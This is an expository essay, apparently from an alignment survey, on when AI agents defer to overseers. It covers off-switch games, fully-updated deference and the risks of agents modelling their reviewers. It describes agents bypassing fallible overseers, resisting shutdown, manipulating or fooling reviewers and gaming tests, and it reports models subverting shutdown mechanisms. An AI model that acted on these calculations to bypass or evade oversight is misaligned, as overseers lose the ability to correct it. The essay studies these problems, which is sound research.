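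In the mathematics, a parameter θ stands for the person's goal. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, what each of them does, and θ. The person knows θ. The machine assigns a probability to each value that θ might have and updates these probabilities whenever she acts:

P(θ | her action) ∝ P(her action | θ) × P(θ)

The term P(her action | θ) is a model of the person. It gives the probability that she would take a particular action if θ described what she wants, and without it the machine could learn nothing from watching her. For the billing agent, θ might be whether the developer cares that old invoices stay unchanged. If she once rejected an edit to historical records in another project, the agent can raise its estimate of the probability that she cares, but only if it assumes that her rejections are related to what she wants.

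### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a very small assistance game to ask whether a machine has any reason to leave its off switch working. The machine is considering one action, such as deleting the old billing table, which is worth an unknown amount U to the overseer. It moves first and has three choices:

- It can act at once, bypassing her. The payoff is U.
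- It can switch itself off. The payoff is 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She knows U, and she either lets the action go ahead, for a payoff of U, or switches the machine off, for a payoff of 0.

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets an action worth U go ahead. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U], where E means the average over everything the machine thinks U might be. Without her, the best it can do is the larger of E[U] and 0. Its incentive to wait is the difference:

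Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The value of waiting depends on π, the machine's model of the overseer. Suppose the machine assumes that she approves the action with a fixed probability p, whatever it is worth. Waiting is then worth p × E[U], which is never more than the larger of E[U] and 0. If the action is worth 35 on average and she approves half the time, waiting yields 17.5, while acting immediately yields 35. Under this model, her decision to switch the machine off ends the task but gives no information about whether the task was a good idea.

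Such a machine might predict very accurately how often she intervenes, but it does not connect her interventions with the merits of the action. The intervention predictor described earlier, which Guo and colleagues trained on web tasks, likewise has no term for what the user wants, so it would not by itself give an agent a reason to defer.

Now suppose instead that she is perfectly rational and lets the action go ahead exactly when U is at least 0. The paper's Theorem 1 says that the incentive becomes

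Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) )

The machine's incentive to defer is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The overseer allows the action only if it is good, and when she stops a bad one, the machine is better off by its own standard for having waited. Her decision gives the machine information with no downside, and such information never has negative expected value. The argument holds even for a very confident machine, though the incentive shrinks as confidence grows.

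By Corollary 1, an agent that is certain what U is has reason to wait only if the overseer is perfectly rational. If it is sure that the deletion is worth 40 and thinks she wrongly refuses one good request in a hundred, waiting yields 39.6, so it does better to go ahead without her. Unless the overseer is perfect, then, the agent has reason to defer only if it is unsure what U is and she is good at choosing, or it at least believes she is.

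Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined these two requirements in one formula for the case where the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

Here π′(U) is how steeply her chance of approving rises as the action gets better, and a correction is any decision that overrides the machine's best guess. The first part is what she contributes by responding to the action's merits, and the second is what the machine would lose if her corrections were random. The second outweighs the first in the paper's example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what to do, and the toddler's choices are little evidence of whether it should stop, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. Few people would object to that, but under the formula a toddler and a tired software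 developer differ only in degree, and the agent has to decide where on that scale its overseer is.

Designers cannot solve the problem by making the agent extremely uncertain. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated an agent that was more uncertain than its evidence justified, it deferred more but produced less value for its users, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

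### How much error deference can survive

Suppose the billing agent thinks there is a 0.05 probability that something still reads the old table. It thinks deleting the table would be worth −60 to the developer in that case and +40 otherwise. Deleting it at once is worth 0.95 × 40 − 0.05 × 60 = 35 on average. Asking a perfect overseer first is worth 0.95 × 40 = 38, because she would block the deletion in the bad case. The gain from asking is 3, which agrees with Theorem 1 because 3 is the smaller of 38 and 3.

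Now suppose she gives the wrong answer at a rate *e*, whether the deletion is good or bad. Asking yields

38 × (1 − e) − 3 × e = 38 − 41e

and this exceeds 35 only while *e* is below 3/41, or about 7.3%. If the agent estimates that she is tired and gets one decision in ten wrong, asking yields 33.9, and by its own reckoning it should delete the table without her.

The result is very sensitive to the agent's confidence. In the table, the two outcomes stay the same and only the probability that the deletion is good changes.

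| Chance that the deletion is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a perfect overseer | Error rate above which asking no longer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 24 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 32 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 35 | 38 | 7.3% |
| 0.99 | 39 | 39.6 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 39.9 | 39.96 | 0.15% |

If the agent's confidence is 0.6, it should ask any overseer who is right more than half the time. At 0.999, it should bypass any overseer who errs more than about once in 670 decisions, and everyone errs more often than that. An estimate that the overseer is tired therefore has little effect on an unsure agent but can remove a confident agent's reason to defer. The calculation takes the agent's confidence as given, whether or not it is justified.

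The constant error rate is a simplification. It follows Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, who let the overseer pick the better option with some fixed probability. In the original paper, she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable overseer. This makes little difference to the break-even point in the example. Asking stops paying at a β of about 16, when she would refuse a good deletion 7.7% of the time and approve a bad one 2.4% of the time.

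The kind of mistake she makes matters much more, and Wängberg and colleagues allow the error rate to differ between good and bad actions. If she wrongly refuses good deletions at rate *r* and wrongly approves bad ones at rate *b*, asking is better than acting without asking only when 38r + 3b is below 3. An overseer who approves everything unread has r = 0 and b = 1, so asking her yields exactly 35, the same as not asking, and the agent has no reason either to consult her or to bypass her. If she catches every bad deletion but refuses 8% of the good ones, asking yields slightly less than 35. So in this model her wrong refusals give the agent a motive to bypass her, even though her wrong approvals are what endanger the billing records.

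The agent will then not ask if asking has any drawback. Even with a perfect overseer, the gain from asking at 0.95 is only 3, so an agent that values ten minutes of her meeting at more than 3 will not interrupt it.

The off-switch game counts both skipping a question and resisting a stop as bypassing the overseer, but an agent that does the first may not do the second. If the billing agent deletes the table without asking, the overseer loses her chance to object beforehand, but the agent may still halt when she types "stop". The theory most naturally explains when an agent should ask, and it explains less about agents that have already received an instruction.

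### Disobeying a fallible overseer

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that decides whether to follow a person's orders after receiving them. At each step she orders an action, and the robot infers her values from all her orders so far. They define obedience as the probability that the robot follows the order, and the autonomy advantage as the extra reward it earns compared with following the order. This advantage is zero for a robot that always obeys. For an ideal robot with a correct model of the person, it is never negative, and it is positive unless she is perfectly rational. As the ideal robot learns, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best ones available.

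This argument supports some disobedience, but only if the robot's model is right. The same paper also simulates robots with wrong models, using ten actions and ten features, which are considerations that make an action better or worse for the person. A robot whose model lacked some of the features that mattered to her was less obedient than it should have been, and it could do worse than one that obeyed blindly. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features erred towards obedience and still did better than blind obedience. Suppose a tax rule requires old invoices to stay exactly as customers received them, and the billing agent has no way to represent tax rules. "Leave the invoices alone" may then look like a mistake under every goal the agent can attribute to the developer, which leaves it no reason to obey.

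The effect of misjudging a person's reliability depends on how the robot infers her values. A robot that averages over every set of values she might have will act differently if it overestimates how error-prone she is. A robot that picks the one set of values that best explains her orders will act the same either way, because a wrong estimate of her error rate rescales its estimates without changing which action ranks highest. This second robot is also at least as obedient to her first order as any other robot that learns her values from her orders. So an agent may do better to leave the overseer's estimated reliability out of its decision, even if it has an estimate.

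Milli and colleagues also propose a safeguard. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulations, and checks how often it would have chosen the same actions based on the values it inferred. If the match is poor, the robot is probably missing something the overseer cares about, and it goes on obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but should err on the side of obedience for now.

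In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2017) objected that such checks fail when the fault lies in the part of the program that does the checking. ("CIRL", or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for assistance games.) In his example, a robot can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, depending on her values. The programmers have written the reward correctly in nine cases out of ten. In the tenth, they have made a sign error, and the robot computes +54 where it should compute −50.

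The faulty robot prefers the gamble whatever the person's values are, so nothing it learns about them can change its choice. It ignores her order to shut down even though it assumes she is right more than 99% of the time. A faulty robot is offered a bad gamble in 5% of games, and this loses 2.5 on average, more than the remaining games can gain. When Carey instead hard-coded the robot to obey shutdown commands, the person could order the sure reward, shut the robot down if it disobeyed, and average 0.9.

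The robot in this game models the person's reliability well but her values badly. That is worrying because a stop command is most valuable when something in the agent has gone wrong, and the theory guarantees obedience only if the agent is working correctly. Carey invented the probabilities, so the game shows only that such failures are possible. Hard-coding also has gaps, since a robot that knows about the override may take a route on which the command cannot reach it. Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately from everything the agent believes about people.

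*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as one over whether ignoring a shutdown command from someone likely to choose badly is a feature or a bug. Much depends on whether the overseer or the agent is more likely to make a mistake. An agent that uses its own estimates to decide this is relying on estimates that may themselves be faulty.

### When the agent knows something the overseer doesn't

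In the original game the overseer knows exactly what the action is worth, but the billing developer doesn't, because she hasn't heard about the rewritten invoices. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an overseer's missing information can by itself give an agent a reason not to defer, even when the overseer is perfectly rational and both want the same outcome.

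In one of their examples, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant obtains some code that works on only one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
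| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the assistant always asks and cannot tell her what kind of code it has, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code averages −1, and approve on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The overall average is then 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, she still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the overall average rises to 7/4. This is the best the pair can do, and it means the assistant bypasses her half the time.

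But if the assistant can tell her what kind of code it has, she can approve exactly the two combinations that work, and the average is 2. More generally, the same paper shows that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, there is always a best joint policy in which it always defers. The billing agent should therefore mention the invoices when it asks for permission, because that makes her answer worth waiting for.

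Partial improvements are less reliable. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks about every kind of code when the person can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the full number, it runs one kind without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant defers to her less even though she is better informed. Her extra knowledge allows a better division of decisions, in which the assistant makes some alone. Letting the agent send slightly more information can also reduce deference. An agent can even gain by leaving her less informed if she does not consider what its decision to ask reveals. These results come from games with a single decision and free feedback, so they do not establish how often the effects occur in practice.

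Private information also means that an agent needs a more detailed overseer model than the original game suggested. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions that together ensure that an assistance-game agent will shut down whenever an attentive person would ask it to. One is that the agent knows what she has been able to observe, which is the knowledge layer of the overseer model. Another is that she never asks for a shutdown when none is needed, which is an assumption about the person that modelling her cannot make true.

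### Learning from what the overseer does

Assistance games are meant to start with an agent that learns from behaviour, but in the original off-switch game the agent is just given a set of beliefs. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon added the learning step. In their version, the person first sends the agent a record of her choices between pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter. The agent estimates her tastes from this record and can then act on a new proposal, keep to the status quo, or let her decide.

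Their results match the original ones. Deferring is always optimal if the overseer never errs and the agent is uncertain, and never optimal if she sometimes errs and the agent has no uncertainty. If she sometimes errs and the agent is uncertain, whether deferring is optimal depends on the numbers, as in the billing example. When communication reduces the payoff, an agent without uncertainty never defers, even to an overseer who never errs.

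Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the agent learned from 30 noisy choices. Agents sometimes deferred if they kept a range of estimates, but never if they kept only a single best estimate. The researchers conclude that designers should avoid models that give no measure of their uncertainty, such as ordinary neural networks.

This seems to conflict with Milli and colleagues' finding that the robot with a single estimate was more obedient, but the agents in the two studies make their decisions at different points. In the obedience study, the robot has already received an order and uses it to revise its estimate. In the signalling game, the agent must decide whether to ask before it hears the answer, and an agent with only one estimate has no doubts for the answer to resolve. A single best estimate can therefore be enough for following instructions even if it is useless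 for deciding when to ask for them. Language-model agents can express doubt in words but may not act on it, so whether they have the kind of uncertainty that makes asking worthwhile is an empirical question.

A more sophisticated model of the overseer can also make an agent easier to redirect. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) calls a robot corrigible if the person can steer it to any goal she might have, which is different from accepting a shutdown. In the paper's example, two blocks are already stacked, and a person and a robot each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Suppose the person wants A but the robot starts out 20% confident of that.

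She moves first and places her block at the side. A standard robot assumes that she is just doing the task, as if she were working alone. Someone who wanted A would always make this move and someone who wanted B would make it half the time, so the robot's confidence in A rises to

(2 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.2) = 1/3

The robot still considers B more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes B, the wrong shape. If she had put her block on top instead, the robot would have completed B by adding one at the side. When the robot's initial confidence in A is below one third, she has no move that gets A built.

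The improved robot assumes that she chooses her moves knowing that it will interpret them. If she wanted B, she could have shown it by putting her block on top, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants A. It becomes nearly certain of this and builds the right shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to find the best joint strategy when every goal has its own signal and the person can send it without penalty.

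The proof assumes an almost perfectly rational person, and the tests were calculations without human participants. Someone who wants B and isn't thinking about signals will place her block at the side half the time, and the improved robot will then build A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot is still more responsive to what the person does. That helps an overseer who knows how the robot will interpret her actions, but a developer who types "leave the invoices alone" in a hurry may not have considered which other instructions she could have chosen.

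### What happens when the agent has finished learning

If uncertainty is what makes an agent defer, then learning should gradually make it stop. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from an online reference work on alignment, turns this into an objection to the whole approach. Suppose an agent has been pursuing one goal when it sees people approaching the off switch. It concludes that the goal was wrong and that two others are now equally likely. A compromise between the two would score 50 whichever is correct. If it shuts down, people will pursue the right goal themselves and score 60. Shutting down beats compromising, so the agent seems to be safe. (The numbers are illustrative.)

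But the agent could also avoid the shutdown, keep studying people until it knows which goal is correct, and then pursue that goal more effectively than they could, for a score of perhaps 100. An agent that expects to learn enough later therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now. Designing the agent to believe it cannot learn from people doesn't help, because its deference depended on believing that people's actions reveal what is right.

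This is harmless if the agent ends up with the right goal. The objection matters if a flaw in how the agent learns from people makes it certain of something false, so that it sees no further reason to listen. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. People argue that it should let them shut it down, because whatever they went on to make would at least be the right colour, but the AI asks them what the colour is and then gets rid of them.

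The same post reports replies from Russell and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the research institute behind the objection. Russell argued that specifying how to learn human values is much easier than listing them, just as writing a square-root algorithm is easier than working out the root of a trillion-digit number in one's head. He also maintained that the AI would still let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original paper. Yudkowsky agreed that learning values is progress towards an AI that nobody needs to correct, but he saw no progress towards one that accepts correction when it has learned the wrong values.

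The objection is strongest against an agent that can hold off a shutdown and learn almost everything it needs without its overseer's help. A coding agent on a one-hour job is far from that, but a weaker version of the objection already applies to it, as the earlier table shows. An agent that has watched a developer for a year and is 99.9% sure of her answer has almost nothing to gain by asking. As its model of her improves, it has less reason to consult her, so she gets fewer chances to find out that the model is wrong.

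### An agent that knows she wants to stay in charge

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, offered a different reason for deference in his 2017 essay *Corrigibility*. Most overseers want to know what their AI system is doing and to be able to correct it. An agent that tries to satisfy its overseer's present preferences would therefore keep her informed and let her correct it. The agent doesn't need to know her deepest values, and its model of her preferences can be wrong in many other places. As long as it gets this preference roughly right, she can help repair the rest.

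This kind of deference does not disappear as the agent learns more, and growing more certain that the developer wants a say strengthens the agent's reason to ask her. In the billing example, suppose she places a value of 5 on being asked before a deletion, whatever she then decides. At 95% confidence, asking is worthwhile until her error rate reaches about 20%, compared with 7.3% without that value. At 99.9% confidence, the limit is still about 13%, compared with 0.15%.

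If the agent misjudges this particular preference, for instance by concluding from thirty unread approvals that she would rather not be asked, she also loses the opportunity to correct the error. And because a value of 5 is finite, a large enough expected gain will outweigh it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) would prevent this by giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over any gain from the task. This is one of several designs that do not rely on uncertainty about preferences.

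Developers' written rules combine these ideas. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to look beyond the literal request to people's ultimate goals and the unstated standards a response should meet. In its Model Spec, OpenAI likewise asks its models to consider the intentions behind instructions. So both companies want their models to infer a good deal about the people they work for, but they restrict how the models may use what they infer. Anthropic rules out influence that bypasses a person's rational agency, and OpenAI rules out steering users through manipulation or by concealing relevant facts.

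Anthropic's reason for deference differs from the one in the off-switch game. It asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, and wants this priority not to depend on Claude's uncertainty about its own judgement. In effect, Anthropic wants Claude to defer even when it is confident it is right, the case in which the incentive to ask nearly vanishes, as the table above shows.

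Models may not behave as written rules say they should. Benavoli and colleagues describe experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which several 2025 models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of tasks. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message. If these models had treated instructions as evidence of what people want, the more authoritative instruction should have made them more willing to stop.

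## The view that agents should know as little as possible about their overseers

The theory of deference requires an agent to understand its overseer well enough to learn from her corrections, but such an agent may also know what she tends to overlook. In early 2019, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* that safety researchers should put more work into AI designs that do not model people.

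They use "human model" to mean anything a system learns in order to predict, imitate or satisfy people, so an overseer model is one kind. They distinguish what people would want on reflection from what they approve when they have little time and information. In the billing example, the developer wants no customer's bill to change, but at minute 40 she will approve any deletion request that looks tidy. A system that learns from her approvals therefore learns only a proxy for what she wants.

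### Why an independent audit is worth more

Suppose engineers want a very capable AI system to design the mass transit network of a new city. They aren't certain the system is safe, so they first run it on data from an invented city, and then from stranger ones. The designs look sensible and come with supporting metrics and arguments. Should the engineers go ahead with the real city?

Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends partly on whether the system modelled people. If it modelled only transit, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also modelled what reviewers like, it may have found a design that merely suits them. Reviewers can't tell the difference, because they rely on the same judgement that the system has learned to satisfy. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student preparing for an exam by studying past papers, where a higher score is less likely to reflect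 knowledge of the material.

Bayes' rule shows how much the review loses:

odds that a design is good, given that it looks good = odds that it is good × P(looks good | good) / P(looks good | bad)

The following numbers are invented for illustration. One design in five is good, and reviewers like 90% of the good ones. The systems differ only in how many of their bad designs the reviewers also like.

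| What the system can do | Bad designs that look good | Chance that a design is good if it looks good |
|---|---|---|
| It knows nothing about the reviewers | 10% | 69% |
| It knows what the reviewers look for | 60% | 27% |
| It makes bad designs look as good as good ones | 90% | 20% |

In the bottom row, the review is worthless, since 20% of the designs were good to begin with.

The table is based on the assumption that knowing about people doesn't improve the designs, which is doubtful for a transit system that people will ride. If 60% of the second system's designs were good, instead of 20%, the reviewers' approval would be as strong a sign of a good design as it is in the top row. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves say that it seems hard even to specify this task without modelling people. But a system can know how commuters travel without knowing how reviewers judge, and the knowledge that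 helps bad designs pass is knowledge of the reviewers. The argument is therefore strongest against giving a system a model of whoever judges its work, which for a coding agent is its overseer.

People also dislike being fooled, so a system that models their preferences well enough would avoid fooling them. Kumar and Garrabrant reply that engineers would then rely heavily on the system having learned this one preference correctly, which is also the weak point of Christiano's argument for deference.

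Keeping an agent ignorant of its overseers does not completely solve the problem. If engineers keep rejecting flawed designs and trying again, they will tend to end up with a version whose flaws they can't see, even if it knows nothing about the engineers. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, but language models face it throughout training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 essay, points out that leading training methods reward outputs that look good to a human or AI judge, and experiments cited in *Observation Interference* (2024) found that optimising for human feedback can teach models to mislead people. Training can therefore favour vague reports even if the agent never works out how they would affect the developer's decision.

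### Bugs that draw on knowledge of people

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that ordinary programming errors can make even a sound theory of safe AI fail in practice, and they expect the worst failures to come from systems that know a lot about people. Their toy example is a sign error, like the one in Carey's gambling robot. Reversing the sign in a system that scores puzzle solutions will produce bad solutions, but the same error in a system that has learned what people value would make it aim for what people most want to avoid.

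Yudkowsky makes the same point in a list of design principles he wrote for a work of fiction. *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reproduces the list. He writes that a system that maximises what people value is close in design to one that minimises it, because the first "knows how to do that and lacks only the putative desire". Even a system that works correctly could attract extortion, since anyone who wants something from it can threaten the people it cares about.

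Manipulation is the more relevant danger for an overseer. An agent with a good psychological model of its operators can more easily exploit their mistakes, hide activity from them or influence their decisions. Kumar and Garrabrant write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small change could turn a system that does one into a system that does the other. They add that a detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that a system trained to predict people might be slightly more likely to develop goal-seeking parts.

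Some evidence suggests that faulty training can draw on a model's knowledge of people in unexpected ways. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans described adding 90 harmless biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, to a model's training data. The model inferred whom the facts described and began to identify as Adolf Hitler. A model that had never read about Hitler could not have failed in this way. However, developers depend on the same knowledge of people when they train a model to behave well. *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* says that the state of the art in alignment involves describing the AI's intended personality in a natural-language document. A model that knew nothing about people could not understand such a document.

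### The behaviorist genie

Yudkowsky proposed the behaviorist genie, an AI that knows little about people. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited orders. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes one whose designers have kept it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It might understand materials and machines extremely well but have only crude ideas about the people who use it.

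The restriction would be difficult to build. The AI would have to recognise whenever it is about to model a person, even indirectly, by modelling something that people partly affect. Predicting what happens after the old billing table is deleted would count, because the result depends on whether a colleague still uses it. Designers might make an exception for the programmers and let the AI model them in enough detail to capture some of their intentions but not enough to manipulate them, though it isn't obvious that such a level of detail exists. If human monitors had to approve each new topic instead, an AI that proposed a new way of modelling people every second would overwhelm them.

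Yudkowsky thinks most of corrigibility would still have to be solved for this design, but that the AI's ignorance of minds might make that work significantly easier. Designers would still need a way to make the AI stop, such as Carey's shutdown module.

A commenter on the article doubted that the restriction would help much, arguing that if an AI becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble some other way. This seems too strong, because a second safeguard can be useful even when the first is imperfect. The commenter also thought it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for safety, and so far the leading developers have not accepted it.

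In the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano doubted that an AI could follow orders at all without predicting its user. He saw little hope of defining an instruction like "do no harm" without predicting what the user would call harm. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious AI could make a burrito without predicting what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making. It could try to avoid unnecessary side effects and report any large ones for the user to check, though some of those checks would be needless. Likewise, the billing agent wouldn't need to model the developer to stop before changing any record that the approved plan doesn't mention. It would have stopped at minute 25, but it would also stop for many changes that she wouldn't mind.

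They also disagreed about which predictions are dangerous. Christiano expected most mistakes about the user to be harmless as long as the AI got the basics right, such as knowing that she doesn't want to die. Yudkowsky was more worried about correct predictions, because an AI that searches hard for plans its user will approve may find one that she approves by mistake and that could kill her. Christiano accepted that something could go wrong if an AI optimised its plans to avoid her objections, but he thought designers should never let an AI do this. The danger of an agent's model of its overseer therefore depends largely on whether the agent uses it to work out what she wants or to search for something she will accept.

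Yudkowsky's later list of principles leaves some room for the first use. It includes a rule against modelling other minds "in predictively-accurate detail", but Yudkowsky also assumes that the AI has some model of its operators, which it should not consult while working on an unrelated technical problem. Under such a rule, the billing agent would use only facts about the database to choose how to convert the invoices. It would consider what the developer has and hasn't seen only when it wrote to her.

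### Which thoughts can overseers tell apart?

In February 2021, Garrabrant discussed human models with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, and Bensinger (2021) published an edited transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. By then Garrabrant had a clearer idea of what it means for modelling people to be close to manipulating them. He still thought a system that modelled people might start manipulating them, but his main concern was that overseers looking inside the system could not tell which it was doing. He said the 2019 article had left out this reason, which he now considered the strongest.

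He thought that 20 years of hard work might enable overseers to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that models a person to help her from one that models her to manipulate her. If an AI should never think about people, any sign that it is doing so is a reason to stop it. But if the billing agent may think about the developer, overseers who find her meeting in its reasoning can't tell from that alone whether the agent would use the fact to help her or to evade her oversight.

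Shah agreed that oversight is harder when the permitted behaviour is close to manipulation, but he was more optimistic that it could work. He also began by arguing that how much an AI models people depends far more on its task than on its training method. People could use their feedback to train an AI that is superb at physics but knows little about them. Garrabrant objected that in the training methods they were discussing, people judge how the AI reached its answer as well as the answer itself. Whether a physics result is correct has little to do with people, but any standard of good reasoning may depend on them more. An AI that learns from their judgements of its reasoning will therefore learn about them.

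Shah accepted this point, which he said he hadn't appreciated before. His rough guess was that feedback on reasoning might give a physics AI ten times as much information about people, but give a sales or marketing AI only about 1% more, since it must know about people anyway.

Shah thought this was also a reason to keep human models. Overseers who judge only results can't object to bad reasoning that happens to produce good ones, and an AI that has to learn to reason by trial and error may reason in ways nobody understands. Avoiding human models would mean giving up a strong form of oversight, so a designer would have to choose between an AI that knows more about its judges and one whose reasoning they have never corrected. Garrabrant acknowledged both risks and did not decide which was greater. He wanted researchers to work on each, because they differ in kind and work on avoiding human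 models was much more neglected.

They disagreed more about whether AI without human models could be useful enough. Garrabrant thought there was a small but real chance that systems expert in science and engineering could solve the most important problems, perhaps by inventing better brain-scanning technology. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) assesses a similar idea called STEM AI. Shah thought a plan that relied on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He agreed that a scientific AI would be less risky if it were only somewhat smarter than people. A vastly smarter one worried him more, because it might have reasons to learn about people and could do so quickly. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to use such systems forever.

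An audience member asked about an AI that reasons about agents in general, which could attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Both speakers thought that a designer who took this approach should probably exclude general reasoning about agents as well. That would rule out a lot of ordinary software work, such as writing a secure login page, which requires thinking about attackers.

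They came closest to agreeing on which work to give AI. Both thought tasks such as physics were safer than tasks that require a detailed understanding of people. In his written summary, Shah supported pushing AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing, though he regarded this as mostly separate from technical safety research.

### What is still feasible

In the same conversation, Garrabrant suggested that commercial developers would have built systems closer to the ones he favoured if nobody had thought about AI safety. Shah thought they would have turned to human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down exactly what to reward, and Garrabrant conceded that Shah was probably right. Human feedback did become a standard way of training language models. These models also start from an enormous amount of human writing. Kumar and Garrabrant had thought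 text and video much more likely to produce human models than computer-generated virtual worlds.

A leading coding agent therefore already knows how busy reviewers behave and what makes a request look routine. It also works for people who leave most of their wishes unstated. Shah and Garrabrant both suspected that AI systems without models of humans would be hard to make competitive, and the demand for general-purpose agents supports their suspicion. Keeping these agents completely ignorant of people is no longer realistic.

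Hiding selected facts is more feasible, but an agent may work them out anyway. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information*, Christiano (2021) considered keeping information about people from an AI so that it would answer questions honestly instead of predicting what a person would say. He noted that the AI could still learn about human thinking from the things people make and the training questions. He was uneasy about any method whose safety depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from increasingly capable systems, and preferred methods that work even if the AI understands people well.

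Parts of the argument still apply, most clearly to narrow scientific systems. Shah cited AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as proof that an AI can do some superhuman science without modelling people. Using such a system instead of a general agent, where it can do the job, makes the audit more independent and may have few drawbacks. The billing migration looks like a job that requires no model of people until the agent finds the invoices that don't fit. Even then, the agent could do it without knowing anything about the developer if she had stated in advance that every customer's total must stay the same, since it could test this directly.

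Designers can also withhold data about a particular overseer from an agent that knows a lot about people in general. The billing agent doesn't need the developer's calendar or the record of her thirty unread approvals to move a table. If she wants requests to arrive at convenient times, a separate scheduling program could read her calendar and hold them until then. The agent might still guess from the speed of her replies that she isn't reading carefully, but even partial ignorance helps. In the transit illustration, if withholding data cut the share of bad designs that look good from 60% to 30%, the chance that an approved design is good would rise from 27% to 43%. Kumar and Garrabrant favoured choosing early between modelling people very well and not modelling them at all, but this calculation suggests that options in between have benefits.

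Another option is to keep the test secret from the agent. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, MacDermott (2025) gives a recent version of the audit argument that doesn't require an AI to be ignorant of people. Suppose only 10% of the models a developer trains are aligned, meaning that they try to do what she wants. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and fails 90% of the others. If she uses the test only at the end and discards every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If she instead trains models to pass the test, and they can easily learn to cheat, MacDermott guesses that the chance stays at about 10%.

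By these numbers, only 18% of models pass the held-back test, so she would need to train between five and six on average to get one that passes. This would be very expensive for a frontier model, but much less so for a small one. MacDermott also accepts that the method helps little if alignment is rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely as the others to pass, the chance that a passing model is aligned rises to just 2%. One reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that developers should train on some measures of alignment and hold others in reserve. The 2026 essay on monitors reaches a similar view, and adds that measures are much more useful for evaluation if developers haven't used them in training.

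Shah's more recent comments are compatible with this. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, he compares using AI for alignment research to hiring people. One risk is hiring someone whose work looks good only because the employer is bad at evaluating it. He thinks the risks are more severe with AI.

A secret test has an advantage over secrecy about people, because a developer can replace a test that leaks but not her own psychology. For the billing migration, she could write a script that compares every customer's total before and after the change, and run it without showing it to the agent. It would catch any rewritten invoice that changed a total, however reassuring the agent's report was. But she would have to think of comparing the totals, and the script would miss a rewrite that changed only the dates.

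## The view that correction depends on the interaction and on what the overseer knows

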